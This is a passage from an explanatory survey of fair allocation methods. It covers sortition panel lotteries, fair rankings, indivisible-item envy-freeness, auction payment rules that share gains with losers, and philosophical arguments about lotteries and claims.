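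Baharav and Flanigan also prove limits on how much a group of liars can gain, assuming that every honest volunteer fits on some valid panel and that every combination of traits in the pool is common. Under Goldilocks, c liars can raise a member's chance by at most order √c/n, while under leximin the gain can be of order c/n. If 1% of volunteers lie, a larger pool therefore reduces the possible gain under Goldilocks but may not under leximin. This guarantee does not cover the liar on the road-toll panel, because no valid panel could include a graduate opponent before the lie.

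Organisers can also set the lowest and highest chance of selection, α and β, themselves, using the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025). It keeps every volunteer's chance within these limits and meets the quotas as closely as it can, allowing for panel members who drop out at the last minute. In the paper's tests on real pools, the achievable error in meeting the quotas rose roughly linearly as the limits tightened.

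In the road-toll pool, the error comes from the limits on individual chances. If everyone must have a chance between 4 and 20 percent, the 19 graduate opponents hold at least 0.76 seats on average and the non-graduate supporter at most 0.2. The panel will therefore have, on average, at least 0.56 more graduates than supporters of the toll, although the quotas require two of each. Organisers who insist on the quotas cannot choose a β below 19 times α.

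### Picking at random from all valid panels

A newer approach gives every valid panel the same chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) shows that this maximises entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the draw is, subject only to the quotas. The rule is easy to explain as drawing the required number of volunteers at random and redrawing until the panel meets the quotas. Doing this literally would take far too long, so the paper's algorithm counts the ways to complete a partly filled panel and uses the counts to fill the seats with the right probabilities. It produced a panel for 78 of 86 real pools within a 20-minute limit.

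The next table compares the rules on the road-toll pool of 60. The last column instead assumes a pool with 200 graduate supporters, 200 non-graduate opponents, 199 graduate opponents and still only one non-graduate supporter. Maximising the product of all the chances is a version of proportional fairness.

| Rule | Non-graduate supporter | Each graduate opponent | Everyone else | Non-graduate supporter in a pool of 600 |
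|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.5% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Random valid panel | 17.4% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| Goldilocks | 29.1% | 1.5% | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| Largest product of chances | 66.7% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 66.7% |
| Maximin and leximin | 97.4% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 99.7% |

The figures for the non-graduate supporter are also the chances someone would get by falsely claiming to be one. If the pool were ten times as large, that chance would be about a tenth as large under minimax and under a random valid panel, but it would not fall under leximin. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under the same kind of assumptions, a random valid panel resists lying as well as minimax does, without minimax's tendency to give many people no chance of selection.

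It still leaves some people with very little. The table below gives results for the 47 real pools on which all four methods worked.

| Rule | Lowest chance (median pool) | Highest chance (average) | Gini index (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 0.1% | 87.6% | 0.505 |
| Random valid panel | 0.8% | 90.9% | 0.478 |
| Goldilocks | 5.0% | 95.8% | 0.443 |
| Leximin | 5.2% | 97.5% | 0.441 |

Organisers can combine the approaches by computing the chances that leximin or Goldilocks would give, then using a second algorithm to look for the most unpredictable lottery with those chances. This algorithm gives each volunteer a weight, draws panels according to the weights, and raises the weights of people who appear too rarely. The method is slow, and it handled leximin's chances for only 48 of the 86 pools.

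Choosing the most unpredictable lottery among those with the same individual chances is useful because column generation uses very few panels, and individual chances don't determine who serves together. De Azevedo and Gölz hid the quotas for one category at a time, such as age, and checked how often the panels met them anyway. Many column-generation lotteries contained no panel that met the hidden quotas. The most unpredictable lotteries with the same individual chances met them more often, and their panels also included about 10 percent more distinct combinations of traits.

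### Rankings

Group quotas also apply to rankings, for example when a recruitment site must show enough men and women near the top of a list of candidates. García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021), in *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, measure the harm to each person by the number of places they lose compared with a ranking on merit alone.

In one example with eight people, the men rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th on merit, and the women rank 3rd, 6th, 7th and 8th. At least half of the top three, top four and so on must be men and at least half must be women, rounding down. The merit order breaks this rule because it has only one woman in the top four. The best single ranking, with people numbered by merit, is 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 7, 5, 8. Persons 1 and 2 keep their places, person 4 drops one place and person 5 drops two. In every valid ranking, somebody drops at least two places.

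A lottery over four valid rankings spreads the loss:

| Probability | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1, 4, 3, 7, 2, 6, 5, 8 |
| 1/2 | 2, 1, 3, 6, 4, 8, 5, 7 |
| 1/16 | 2, 1, 3, 7, 5, 6, 4, 8 |
| 3/16 | 5, 1, 3, 7, 2, 6, 4, 8 |

Each man now loses 0.75 places on average. Persons 6, 7 and 8 each gain one place, and person 3 stays third. (The paper prints the second ranking with its last two people in the opposite order, which would cost person 5 an average of 1.25 places and contradict its stated result.)

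The best positions the rule allows the four men are 1, 2, 5 and 7, which add up to 15, while their merit positions add up to 12. The men therefore lose at least three places between them in any valid ranking. An equal split gives each man an expected loss of 0.75 places, and no lottery can make the largest expected loss smaller.

García-Soriano and Bonchi call such a lottery maxmin-fair, meaning that nobody's expected result can improve without worsening that of someone who was doing no better. This applies the leximin principle to places gained or lost instead of chances of a seat. Their algorithm finds these lotteries efficiently and needs only a manageable number of rankings, so an organiser can publish the whole lottery before drawing from it.

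Maxmin-fair lotteries preserve merit order within each group on average. In the example, the men's average positions are 1.75, 2.75, 4.75 and 5.75, in the same order as their merit. If a stronger candidate had a worse average position than a weaker one of the same sex, the stronger candidate would also have lost more relative to merit. Swapping the two in some of the draws would help the stronger candidate, who was worse off, without breaking the group rule, so the original lottery could not have been maxmin-fair. Individual draws need not follow the order, and the fifth-best candidate comes first with probability 3/16.

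A recruiter who wants the best candidates at the top may not want this. Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, instead maximise the ranking's usefulness to the reader under two conditions. Each candidate must have at least a set chance of appearing on a given page of results, and every ranking drawn must satisfy the group rule.

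Earlier lotteries often satisfied the group rule only on average. A page of ten people that should include five from each group could easily be off by about three, the square root of ten. Such lotteries would not satisfy a law that requires balance on every page.

The algorithm guarantees a fraction of the best achievable usefulness. The fraction is 0.81 when two groups alternate in pairs of positions and lower positions get a standard discount. It is below 1 because a candidate who should be first in a pair may come second. In experiments, the rankings were at most 6 percent less useful than those of existing methods, which did not always meet both conditions.

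### When there are many items

When there is only one item, somebody always goes without. *For One and All*, by Scarlett, Teh and Zick, studies how far individual and group fairness can coexist when there are many indivisible items and one person can receive several. Both of its fairness conditions are forms of envy-freeness up to one good, which Birmpas and colleagues apply to groups of advertisers. The individual condition compares people's bundles, and the group condition compares groups' average value per member.

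Neither condition guarantees the other. Suppose two groups have two members each, and everyone values the four items at 10, 10, 1 and 1. Giving each person one item satisfies the individual condition. But if one group gets both items worth 10, its average is 10 and the other group's is 1. Removing one of those items still leaves that group with an average of 5, so the group condition fails.

The reverse can happen when one group has two members and the other has one. Suppose three items are worth 10, 1 and 1. If the pair receives the item worth 10 and the single person receives the other two, neither group envies the other by more than one item. But one member of the pair has nothing, and would still envy the single person if one of that person's items were removed, because the remaining item is worth 1.

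When members of the same group value the items alike, a simple procedure satisfies both conditions. The next pick goes to the group with the fewest items per member, and within that group to the member with the fewest items. With items worth 10, 10, 1 and 1, each of two groups gets a 10 and a 1. If everyone values the items alike, a related procedure achieves a stricter individual condition, under which removing any one item must eliminate envy. If members of the same group disagree about values, Scarlett and colleagues can still guarantee the individual condition, but only a third of the group condition, and only in an average sense.

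The public body distributing the items may value them differently than the recipients do. A city council, for example, may count homes by floor area while families care about location. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Group Equitability and Individual Envy-Freeness in the Allocation of Indivisible Items*, require the groups' average values, as judged by the public body, to be equal up to one item. They show that this is compatible with individual envy-freeness up to one good when all recipients value the items alike, when the recipients and the public body rank the items in the same order, or when the public body sorts the items into two classes.

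These results help most when each person receives many items, because a difference of one item is then small compared with a whole bundle. They help little with homes, car licences or assembly seats, even when there are thousands to give out, because each person receives at most one. In that case the individual condition permits any allocation, just as it does with a single item, including allocations that give some people no chance.

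## Sharing the gains through payments

Quotas and lotteries change who can get the item, but most people still go without when there are few items and many bidders. Money is easier to divide, so Finster and colleagues separate the choice of who gets the item from the choice of who gets the gains from the sale. A standard auction combines the two, but a seller can keep selling to the highest bidders and use payments to share the gains differently.

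### One price or many

Suppose three people each want one of two identical items, and their valuations are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. In a uniform-price auction, both winners pay the highest losing bid, and truthful bidding is optimal. If the valuations are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the winners pay 0.3 each and gain 0.6 and 0.3 respectively.

Pay-as-bid pricing extends the first-price auction to several items, so everyone again bids below their valuation. The equilibrium bid for a valuation v is v(3 − 2v)/(6 − 3v). The strongest bidder bids 0.33 and gains 0.57, and the second bids 0.26 and gains 0.34. The gap between their gains shrinks from 0.30 to 0.23 because the stronger bidder now pays more than the other.

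The loser gets zero under both rules, since only winners pay and nobody receives money. So the gap between the second winner and the loser widens from 0.30 to 0.34.

Finster and colleagues prove that with private valuations, pay-as-bid pricing narrows the gap in surplus between any two winners if the distribution of valuations is log-concave (the logarithm of its density is concave). Uniform, normal and exponential distributions are all log-concave. Under such a distribution, a bidder whose valuation is one unit higher bids at most one unit more, so the winner with the higher valuation pays more but keeps at least as much surplus as the other.

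Payments can narrow the gap between winners' gains without making any winner much better off. In one example, eight bidders compete for five items and their valuations all happen to be low. The winners gain between 0.02 and 0.28 under a uniform price and between 0.02 and 0.11 under pay-as-bid. Switching to pay-as-bid leaves the four strongest winners worse off and the fifth almost no better off, while the seller collects 0.70 instead of 0.30. The Gini index of the winners' gains falls only from 0.38 to 0.30. Both rules raise the same revenue on average, so in other sales the winners keep more under pay-as-bid.

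Pay-as-bid can also widen the gaps between winners' gains. Suppose five people bid for four items, and each valuation is close to 1 with 98 percent probability and otherwise close to 0. Under a uniform price, winners with valuations near 1 pay the same and gain nearly the same. Under pay-as-bid, a low bid still wins if one rival bids even less, so some people gamble on that. Bids from people who value an item at about 1 range from almost 0 to about 0.92, so their gains differ too.

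The comparison also changes if the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much, as with something bought for resale. A uniform price then gives all winners the same gain, while pay-as-bid makes the most optimistic bidders pay the most for the same thing. In another example with eight bidders and five items, each winner gains 0.10 under a uniform price, but under pay-as-bid the top three winners each lose 0.17 and the fifth gains 0.09.

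Many items fall between these extremes, and for these a seller can charge a mixture of the winner's own bid and the highest losing bid. If a share c of the value is common to all bidders and the distribution is log-concave, Finster and colleagues show that the winner's own bid should make up at least 1 − c of the price, because any smaller weight gives wider gaps. Pay-as-bid also gives narrower gaps than a uniform price whenever c is at most one half. Governments use both formats to sell their debt, and most electricity markets use a uniform price.

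### Equal gains for every bidder

When valuations are partly private, no mixture of these prices removes the gaps between winners, but more flexible payments can. Finster and colleagues construct a rule that sells to the highest bidders, charges losers nothing and gives every winner the same gain, without reducing the seller's expected revenue. With three bidders and two items, each winner gains (2y − y²)/(2 − 2y), where y is the loser's valuation, which is about 0.36 when y is 0.3. When y is above about 0.59, this gain exceeds 1, so the seller has to pay both winners to take the items.

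Their main theorem also covers the losers. For any allocation rule in which a higher valuation never lowers the chance of winning, there is a payment rule that leaves every bidder with the same utility in every outcome. Let qᵢ(z) be bidder i's chance of winning with a bid of z, averaged over the other bidders' valuations. Let gᵢ(v) be the area under qᵢ from 0 to v, which is the bidder's interim expected utility in an ordinary auction, and let mᵢ be the average of gᵢ over all the valuations that bidder i might have. For private valuations, everyone ends with

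ū = Σᵢ [gᵢ(vᵢ) − mᵢ] + the largest of the mᵢ

A winner pays their valuation minus ū, and a loser receives ū. If ū is negative, the loser pays. When values are partly common, the same formula applies with every gᵢ and mᵢ multiplied by 1 − c + c/n, where n is the number of bidders.

The theorem assumes that valuations are independent and that everyone knows their distributions. Bidders must also be risk neutral and able to pay whatever the formula requires.

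For any one bidder, the other bidders' brackets average zero, so a truthful bidder with valuation v expects gᵢ(v) plus a constant. This matches the utility in Myerson's formula, and a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning, so truthful bidding is optimal.

With three bidders and two items, a bidder loses only if both rivals have higher valuations, so q(z) = 1 − (1 − z)² and g(v) = v² − v³/3. The average of g is 1/4, which gives

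ū = g(v₁) + g(v₂) + g(v₃) − 1/2

For valuations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the three terms are 0.567, 0.288 and 0.081, so each bidder ends up with about 0.44. The winners pay 0.46 and 0.16, the loser receives 0.44, and the seller keeps 0.19.

| Payment rule | Utility at 0.9 | Utility at 0.6 | Utility at 0.3 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Pay-as-bid | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.58 |
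| Equal among winners | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Equal among all bidders | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

By revenue equivalence, the seller's average revenue is 0.5 under all four rules, and each bidder's interim expected utility is also the same. A bidder with a valuation of 0.9 expects 0.57 and one with 0.3 expects 0.08, even under the last rule, which always leaves the bidders with equal amounts. Under that rule, the bidder with the higher valuation expects more because their valuation raises the amount that everyone receives.

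Finster and colleagues assume at least two items, but the proof also works for one. If everyone in the running example believes, as in the interim calculation, that valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the values of g for the six bidders are those in the table of interim utilities, 1.67 for A's top bidder and much less for the rest. The formula then gives every bidder a utility of 0.95. A's top bidder pays 9.05 for the item, the other five receive 0.95 each, and the seller keeps 4.28 instead of 8. Social welfare stays at 10, whereas the score-weighted lottery reduced it to 5.45 and gave the weakest bidder an expected utility of 0.13.

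### When everyone loses

The same formula can leave everyone with a loss. If all three bidders for the two items have a valuation of 0.1, ū is −0.47. Each winner pays 0.57 for an item worth 0.1 to them, and the loser pays 0.47 and receives no item. Under a uniform price, all three would end with zero. When valuations are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, everyone loses in about one sale in four.

The sale to the six bidders is just as fragile. If A's top bidder valued the item at 8 instead of 10, each bidder would lose 0.28, and the seller's revenue would rise from 4.28 to 9.66 even though the item was worth less. Voluntary participation holds only at the interim stage. Losers would have little reason to pay afterwards, so the seller would need deposits, and a household without savings could not safely take part.

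**Truthfulness holds only on average.** If the bidder with a valuation of 0.3 learned that the others had bid 0.9 and 0.6, that bidder could bid just under 0.6 and still not win an item, but raise each bidder's gain from 0.44 to about 0.64 at the seller's expense. The seller would lose even more if all three colluded and bid 1, handing over both items and paying out a total of 2.5.

The seller needs to forecast bidders' valuations accurately. If the seller expected valuations between 0 and 1 but they actually ranged from 0 to 0.5, the average bidder would lose 0.28. Bidders who knew the true range would stay away, or bid below their valuations if they had to take part.

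**Equality costs the seller money when bidders differ in advance.** The theorem allows each bidder to have a different distribution, but the seller must then raise everyone's expected gain to that of the bidder with the best prospects. Suppose one bidder's valuation is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the other's from 0 to 5. In a second-price auction for one item, they expect gains of 2.92 and 0.42, and the seller expects revenue of 2.08. The seller cannot reduce the stronger bidder's 2.92, because that bidder would then expect a loss when their valuation is near 0 and would stay out. The seller must therefore give the weaker bidder another 2.50 on average, which turns the expected revenue into a loss of 0.42. Sharing the gains equally costs the seller nothing only when bidders look alike beforehand, which is rarely true of the groups that quotas and set-asides are meant to help.

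### Payments to losers without a forecast

A seller can pay losers without knowing how bidders' values are distributed if the amount each bidder receives depends only on the other bids. That amount is the constant term in Myerson's payment formula, so bidding truthfully remains a dominant strategy.

One simple version gives each of the six bidders a rebate equal to a sixth of the price that a second-price auction would reach without that bidder. If either A's top bidder or A's second bidder left, the price would be 5, so these two receive 0.83 each. If any one of the other four left, the price would still be 8, so they receive 1.33 each. A's top bidder also gains 2 from the auction. Nobody can lose, the lowest utility is 0.83, and the seller keeps 1 of the 8 it collected. Removing a bidder never raises the price, so the rebates never add up to more than the revenue.

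*On Optimal Linear Redistribution of VCG Payments in Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2008) describes a more refined version, designed independently by Moulin and by Guo and Conitzer. This version returns the largest share of the revenue that a seller can guarantee whatever the bids are. *Endogenous shareholding auctions* (2026) studies auctions that also pay every bidder a subsidy based on the price that the other bids set for that bidder.

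These rules leave bidders with unequal amounts, but their main weakness is that they attract people who do not want the item. A seventh person who bid zero would collect 8/7, or 1.14, and a zero bid under a false name would collect the same. Any rule that never charges losers and sometimes pays them has this problem. Under the rule that equalises everyone's utility, a person with a valuation of zero breaks even on average, because losses in bad sales cancel out gains in good ones. These losses make the rule hard to use, but they also deter people who do not want the item, unless they know that the other bidders value it highly.

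Auction theorists often avoid the issue by assuming that the seller never pays a bidder. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (2026) studies bidders whose willingness to pay can depend on how much money they have left. It shows that if the seller never pays bidders, only one rule sells every item, treats identical bidders equally, always makes truthful bidding optimal, and never leaves a bidder worse off. For identical items, that rule charges all winners a uniform price and gives losers nothing.

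Sellers in the Netherlands have long paid a premium, called *plokgeld*, to the highest losing bidder for driving up the price, as Onderstal describes. *The Amsterdam Auction* (Goeree and Offerman, 2004) found in laboratory experiments that one version of such an auction raised substantially more revenue than the standard formats when some bidders were much stronger than others. But Onderstal sold limited-edition posters online and found that neither of two premium auctions raised more than a second-price auction.

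The premium can encourage weaker bidders, but it shares little of the gain. In the running example, only A's second bidder would receive it, and the other four losers would get nothing. The premium also rewards people for bidding on a house they hope not to buy. In the 2002 version of their paper, Goeree and Offerman point out that house auctions already attract speculators looking for a bargain as well as people who want the house.

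### When the item itself matters

Payments can compensate losers only if money is what they lack. In the running example, equalizing utilities gives groups A and B a total of 2.86 each, but the item always goes to A's top bidder. If the item is a flat, B's three members each receive less than a tenth of what it is worth to A's top bidder, and they still need somewhere to live. If it is a contract that would give a small firm experience, a payment does not provide that experience. Minimum shares and set-asides are designed for such cases.

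The theorem applies to any allocation rule under which a higher valuation never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. The seller could therefore first spread the chances of winning, for instance with a score-weighted lottery, and then use payments to equalise the gains. The lottery would still reduce welfare, and bidders would still risk losses.

A seller can also spread the chances of winning by restricting bids. Jeong and Pycia (2026) show in *First-Price Principle and the Failure of Revenue Equivalence* that a first-price auction for one item can maximise revenue, welfare, bidders' gains or equality if the seller chooses which bids to allow. The seller may need a minimum bid, a cap or gaps in the range of permitted bids, and in some cases an equal subsidy for every bidder.

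A bid cap works by creating ties. Suppose two bidders have valuations drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the seller allows no bid above 1/3. In equilibrium, everyone with a valuation above 1/2 bids 1/3, and ties are broken by a random draw. If the two valuations are 1 and 0.6, each bidder has an even chance of winning, with expected utilities of 0.33 and 0.13. Without the cap, the first bidder would win and gain 0.50, and the second would get nothing. The cap lowers social welfare from 1 to 0.8 and revenue from 0.50 to 0.33. Giving each bidder an equal subsidy would raise both utilities by the same amount without affecting their bids, but it would also pay anyone who entered just to collect it.

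## What losing bidders can claim: a chance, a share of the gains, or nothing

Lotteries and payments both help losing bidders at somebody's expense, usually the seller's. Whether the seller should accept that expense depends on whether it owes the losers a chance of getting the item, a share of what the item is worth, or nothing beyond an honest sale.

### Nothing beyond an honest sale

The argument that losers are owed nothing more has three premises. The item is indivisible, so only one bidder can get it under any rule. The highest bidder values it most, so giving it to anyone else wastes some of its value. And every bidder has something to gain by entering, since nobody yet knows the others' valuations. In the interim calculation for the six bidders, even the one with a valuation of 2 had a positive expected utility. On this view, the losers have no grounds for complaint because they took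 part in a sale they could have won.

The second-price auction also passes a test called equal treatment of equals, under which two bidders with identical preferences must end up equally well off. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought justice meant equality only for equals. If two bidders both value the item at 10 and nobody bids more, one of them wins and pays 10, so both gain nothing. Rules that favour a group fail the test when it is applied to expected utility. For example, the score-weighted lottery gave different prospects to the two bidders who valued the item at 4.

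The weakest premise is that the highest bidder values the item most, which is certain only if value is measured in money. Group B's valuations of 5, 4 and 2 are half of group A's 10, 8 and 4. If this is because B's members are poorer and a dollar matters twice as much to them, then B's top bidder needs the item as much as A's top bidder, and giving it to B would waste nothing. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, makes the same objection about organs for transplant, since a poor patient may need an organ as much as a rich one but be unable to afford it. In Saunders's view, an auction preserves any existing inequality between bidders.

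Defenders of the auction can reply that governments should correct unequal wealth through taxes and benefits and leave individual sales alone. That would be a good answer if governments had already done so, but a city that sells homes today has bidders whose wealth is still unequal.

The premise about prospects fails for people who always lose. The bidder with a valuation of 2 can expect to win once in 3,125 sales, or about once in 260 years with one sale a month. Even that estimate assumes that the rivals' valuations change from sale to sale. If the same six people keep the same valuations, A's top bidder wins every time. Once the others realise this, their expected utility is zero at the interim stage too.

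The view that losing bidders are owed nothing is strongest when they had no claim on the seller to begin with. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of a cook who needs an onion. The cook may have a claim on a neighbour they have helped, but on hardly anyone else. Similarly, someone selling a painting owes the losing bidders very little. A public body that allocates homes or school places usually owes the applicants more.

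### A chance for everyone with a claim

The philosopher John Broome developed an influential argument for lotteries. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asks when fairness requires a random choice, and a 1990 essay called *Fairness* sets out the theory in full. Broome defines a claim as a duty owed to the person who would receive the good, as opposed to other reasons for giving it to them, such as the benefit to society. Claims can come from need, rights or a debt of gratitude, among other things. As Piller reconstructs it, the argument runs as follows:

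1. Fairness is about how people's claims are treated relative to one another. It requires that claims "be satisfied in proportion to their strength".
2. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible item, only giving it to neither of them would be perfectly fair.
3. Withholding the item would usually be a waste, and a claim is also a reason to give the person what they claim. So someone should normally get it, at some cost in fairness.
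4. A lottery gives equal claims equal chances. It treats the claimants equally in one respect, though not in the result, so it is fairer than simply handing the item to one of them.

A lottery is therefore only the second-fairest option, and other considerations can outweigh its fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five anyway because that does so much more good. By the same reasoning, someone who accepts that every Beijing household has a claim to a car licence could still prefer an auction, because the city's lottery lost so much value. Broome offers no formula for weighing fairness against such losses.

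Philosophers disagree about what the losers of a lottery have received. Saunders thinks a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, since almost everyone would rather have a chance than none. Piller argues that Broome's theory does not need this assumption, because a lottery can partly satisfy the requirement of fairness while leaving the losers' claims entirely unsatisfied. This disagreement affects how to measure inequality. In expected utility, a one-in-six chance is worth a sixth of the item, which fits Saunders's view. On Piller's reading, inequality after the draw also matters, and by that standard the free lottery was the most unequal of the three rules compared earlier.

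Another difficulty is that an equal chance can be tiny. At the 0.2 percent odds of Beijing's licence lottery, with two draws a year, an entrant has a 96 percent chance of winning nothing in ten years. Broome treats fairness as purely comparative, so on his view a lottery that gives everyone one chance in a thousand is as fair as one that gives everyone one chance in six. He also says that claims should be satisfied as far as possible, but treats this as a separate requirement from fairness. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, objects to this separation, and *How to Be Absolutely Fair Part I* develops a theory in which fairness has an absolute side as well as a comparative one.

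### Randomising decisions based on predictions

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies Broome's theory to programs that score job applicants or patients. Employers and hospitals typically give the interviews or treatments to the people with the highest scores. Jain and colleagues propose instead that a stronger claim must bring a higher chance and that everyone with a claim must have some chance. Picking the top scorers violates both conditions, because everyone rejected has zero chance, even if some have stronger claims than others. An equal lottery violates the first condition because it ignores the strength of claims.

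Their main example of a rule that meets both conditions is a lottery in rounds. Each round picks one of the remaining people, with chances proportional to their claims. With more than one item, people's overall chances are not proportional to their claims. If three people have claims of 10, 8 and 4 and there are two items, their chances of getting one are 82, 75 and 44 percent, while proportional chances would be 91, 73 and 36 percent.

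The two conditions are also much weaker than proportionality. Raising each claim to the power 20 and dividing the chances in proportion to the results would satisfy both, but the strongest claimant would get almost all of the chance, as with scores in an auction.

Jain and colleagues also argue for randomising because predictions are uncertain. In a standard data set for predicting income, 95 percent of people share their recorded characteristics with both high earners and low earners, so no program can separate them reliably. But uncertainty alone is a poor reason to randomise a single decision. If there is a 60 percent chance that one applicant has a stronger claim than another, choosing that applicant is right 60 percent of the time, while a lottery with 60–40 odds is right 52 percent of the time. The lottery has to be justified by the second applicant's claim to a chance, or by the harm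 done when many decision-makers repeat the same mistake.

### Unequal claims and one chance in a thousand

Broome's argument for giving weaker claims a chance starts from a tie, where two equally needy people should each have an even chance. Broome thinks it implausible that one of them would lose that chance entirely by becoming very slightly less needy. A second-price auction cuts off chances in this way, since a bidder who ties with a top bid of 10 has an even chance of winning and a bidder at 9.99 has none.

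The philosopher Brad Hooker, whom Piller quotes, objects with a case of very unequal claims. One person needs a medicine to save their life, and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life is about a thousand times as important as a finger, a weighted lottery gives the second person about one chance in a thousand. Over a thousand such lotteries, about one person would die so that someone else could keep a finger. Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving the medicine to the first person.

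Piller replies that Broome's theory does not support a lottery here. A lottery might leave the stronger claim unsatisfied, which is more unfair than leaving the weaker one unsatisfied. When the claims are very unequal, that risk outweighs the fairness of giving both people a chance.

A simple model shows where the balance might lie. Let the claims have strengths S and w, with S the larger, and suppose that leaving a claim unsatisfied is unfair in proportion to its strength. Giving the item to the stronger claimant then causes an unfairness of w. A weighted lottery causes an expected unfairness of 2Sw/(S + w), which is larger unless the claims are equal. Suppose also that denying the weaker claimant any chance adds a further unfairness of φw. The lottery is then fairer overall if

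φ > (S − w)/(S + w)

If being denied a chance is half as unfair as being denied the item (φ = 1/2), the lottery is fairer when the stronger claim is less than three times the weaker one. In Hooker's case, the lottery is fairer only if φ exceeds 0.998, so only someone who thought that losing a one-in-a-thousand chance was practically as bad as losing the medicine would hold it.

Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, rejects this kind of balancing and holds that the fairness of a lottery matters only when the options' outcomes are equally fair. If it is always fairer for the stronger claimant to get the item, lotteries are appropriate only between equal claims. This avoids Hooker's problem, but someone very slightly less needy than the top claimant again has no chance.

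Like proportional rules in auctions, weighted lotteries do worst when there are many weak claims. If 999 people each want the medicine to save a finger, the one person who needs it to survive wins only half the time.

One remedy is to hold a lottery among everyone above a threshold. Carey (2024), in *Justice in Hiring*, argues that employers should often choose by lottery among all sufficiently qualified candidates, because each has an equal claim to meaningful work. For the medicine, this would be a lottery among people whose lives are at stake. Anyone just below the threshold has no chance, so Broome's objection to sudden jumps still applies there. But a hospital could defend a line between saving lives and saving fingers far more easily than one between two nearly identical patients.

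### When the same people keep losing

A single lottery produces as many losers as a single auction, but the outcomes differ when the same people compete repeatedly. If the six bidders keep their valuations over ten second-price auctions, A's top bidder wins all ten items. With ten free lotteries instead, each bidder has a 16 percent chance of winning nothing, so on average about one of the six gets no item. The score-weighted lottery is less protective, since A's lowest bidder has a 54 percent chance of losing all ten times.

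Jain and colleagues are especially concerned about repeated exclusion in hiring, where over 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's screening tools. Suppose ten firms each interview ten of the same 100 applicants. If all of them use the same ranking, 90 applicants never get an interview. If each firm holds its own independent lottery with equal odds, the expected number is about 35. A single lottery shared by all ten firms would still exclude 90.

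When sales repeat, some options are also fairer than a lottery. Over six sales, each of the six bidders could get one item, so equal claims would get equal results as well as equal chances. Saunders mentions two people who share a parking space by using it on alternate days. Broome's reasoning therefore supports taking turns when people compete repeatedly for the same thing. A city that cannot arrange this exactly could exclude recent winners or raise the chances of people who have lost before. Neither method helps with an organ or a school place, which people usually need once and at a particular time.

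### A share of the value

Payments can satisfy people's claims if those claims are to the value of a shared resource rather than to the resource itself. This argument assumes that the claimants own the item jointly, that each has a right to an equal share of its value, and that money can stand in for that share. In Saunders's example, two people find a casket on a beach, and it seems fair for one to buy out the other's half.

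Suppose the six bidders own the item jointly and A's top bidder buys it at the second-price auction's price of 8. Each loser receives a sixth of the price, 1.33, and the winner gains 3.33, including their own share. Nobody does worse than in the free lottery, where A's second bidder expects 1.33 and the other losers expect less. This is true in general because the price is at least as high as any loser's valuation, so a sixth of the price is worth at least as much to a loser as a one-in-six chance at the item.

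But the simple version encourages losers to overbid. If A's second bidder bid 9.9 instead of 8, their share would rise to 1.65. The rebates described earlier avoid this, but they give A's second bidder only 0.83, less than the free lottery. The other five still do better than in the free lottery.

Rebates also attract bidders who do not want the item. One answer is to pay everyone with a claim, whether or not they bid. A licence to drive in a crowded city, for example, uses a resource that belongs to all its residents, and those who never bid breathe the same air. But each share would then be small. The 397 million yuan from Shanghai's November auction would come to about 19,500 yuan for each bidder, but only about 16 yuan for each of the city's roughly 25 million residents.

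Unequal wealth is less of a problem for this position than for a plain auction. B's top bidder would pay at most 5 for the item, a low bid that already reflects how much they need the money. A one-in-six chance of the item is worth 0.83 to them, so they would rather have 1.33 in cash.

The stronger objection is that some claims are to the good itself. Saunders thinks a buyout is most defensible when each person is merely free to take the item and nobody owes it to them, as with the casket, and much less defensible when people have a right to it. If a city auctioned school places and compensated the losers, the parents would get the money and the child would go without the place. For a home, enough money to rent a similar one elsewhere could satisfy the claim, but the payments in the running example are far too small for that.

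### Whether group and individual fairness conflict

The two bidders with a valuation of 4 have unequal prospects, which suggests that group fairness and individual fairness conflict. Reuben Binns argued in 2020 that this conflict comes from applying particular measures bluntly and that the principles behind them are compatible.

Some measures of individual and group fairness do not conflict. In *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah relax two individual fairness standards from economics by averaging over groups. One of them, equitability, requires everyone to have the same utility, while the group version requires only that groups have the same average utility. A rule that meets the individual standard therefore meets the group standard for every possible division into groups. For example, the payments that left each of the six bidders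 with 0.95 meet both. The reverse does not hold, since the group lottery equalises the averages but leaves four people with nothing.

Other measures of individual fairness compare people only with others who are similar in some relevant respect. Mendez and Kampik suggest that such measures complement group fairness, because group fairness concerns characteristics that should not matter and individual fairness concerns those that should. In their example, a lender can accept four of six applicants. Three applicants come from each of two groups, and two in each group have the relevant qualification. If the lender accepts two people from each group, it treats the groups equally, but it could still reject a qualified applicant from one group while accepting both qualified applicants from the other. That outcome also contradicts the paper's proposition that group fairness prevents envy between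 people who differ only in their group.

The lender can satisfy both conditions by accepting the four qualified applicants, but only because each group has the same number of them. If one group had two qualified members and the other had one, accepting only those three would give the groups unequal acceptance rates. The lender could then meet both conditions only by accepting all six applicants or none.

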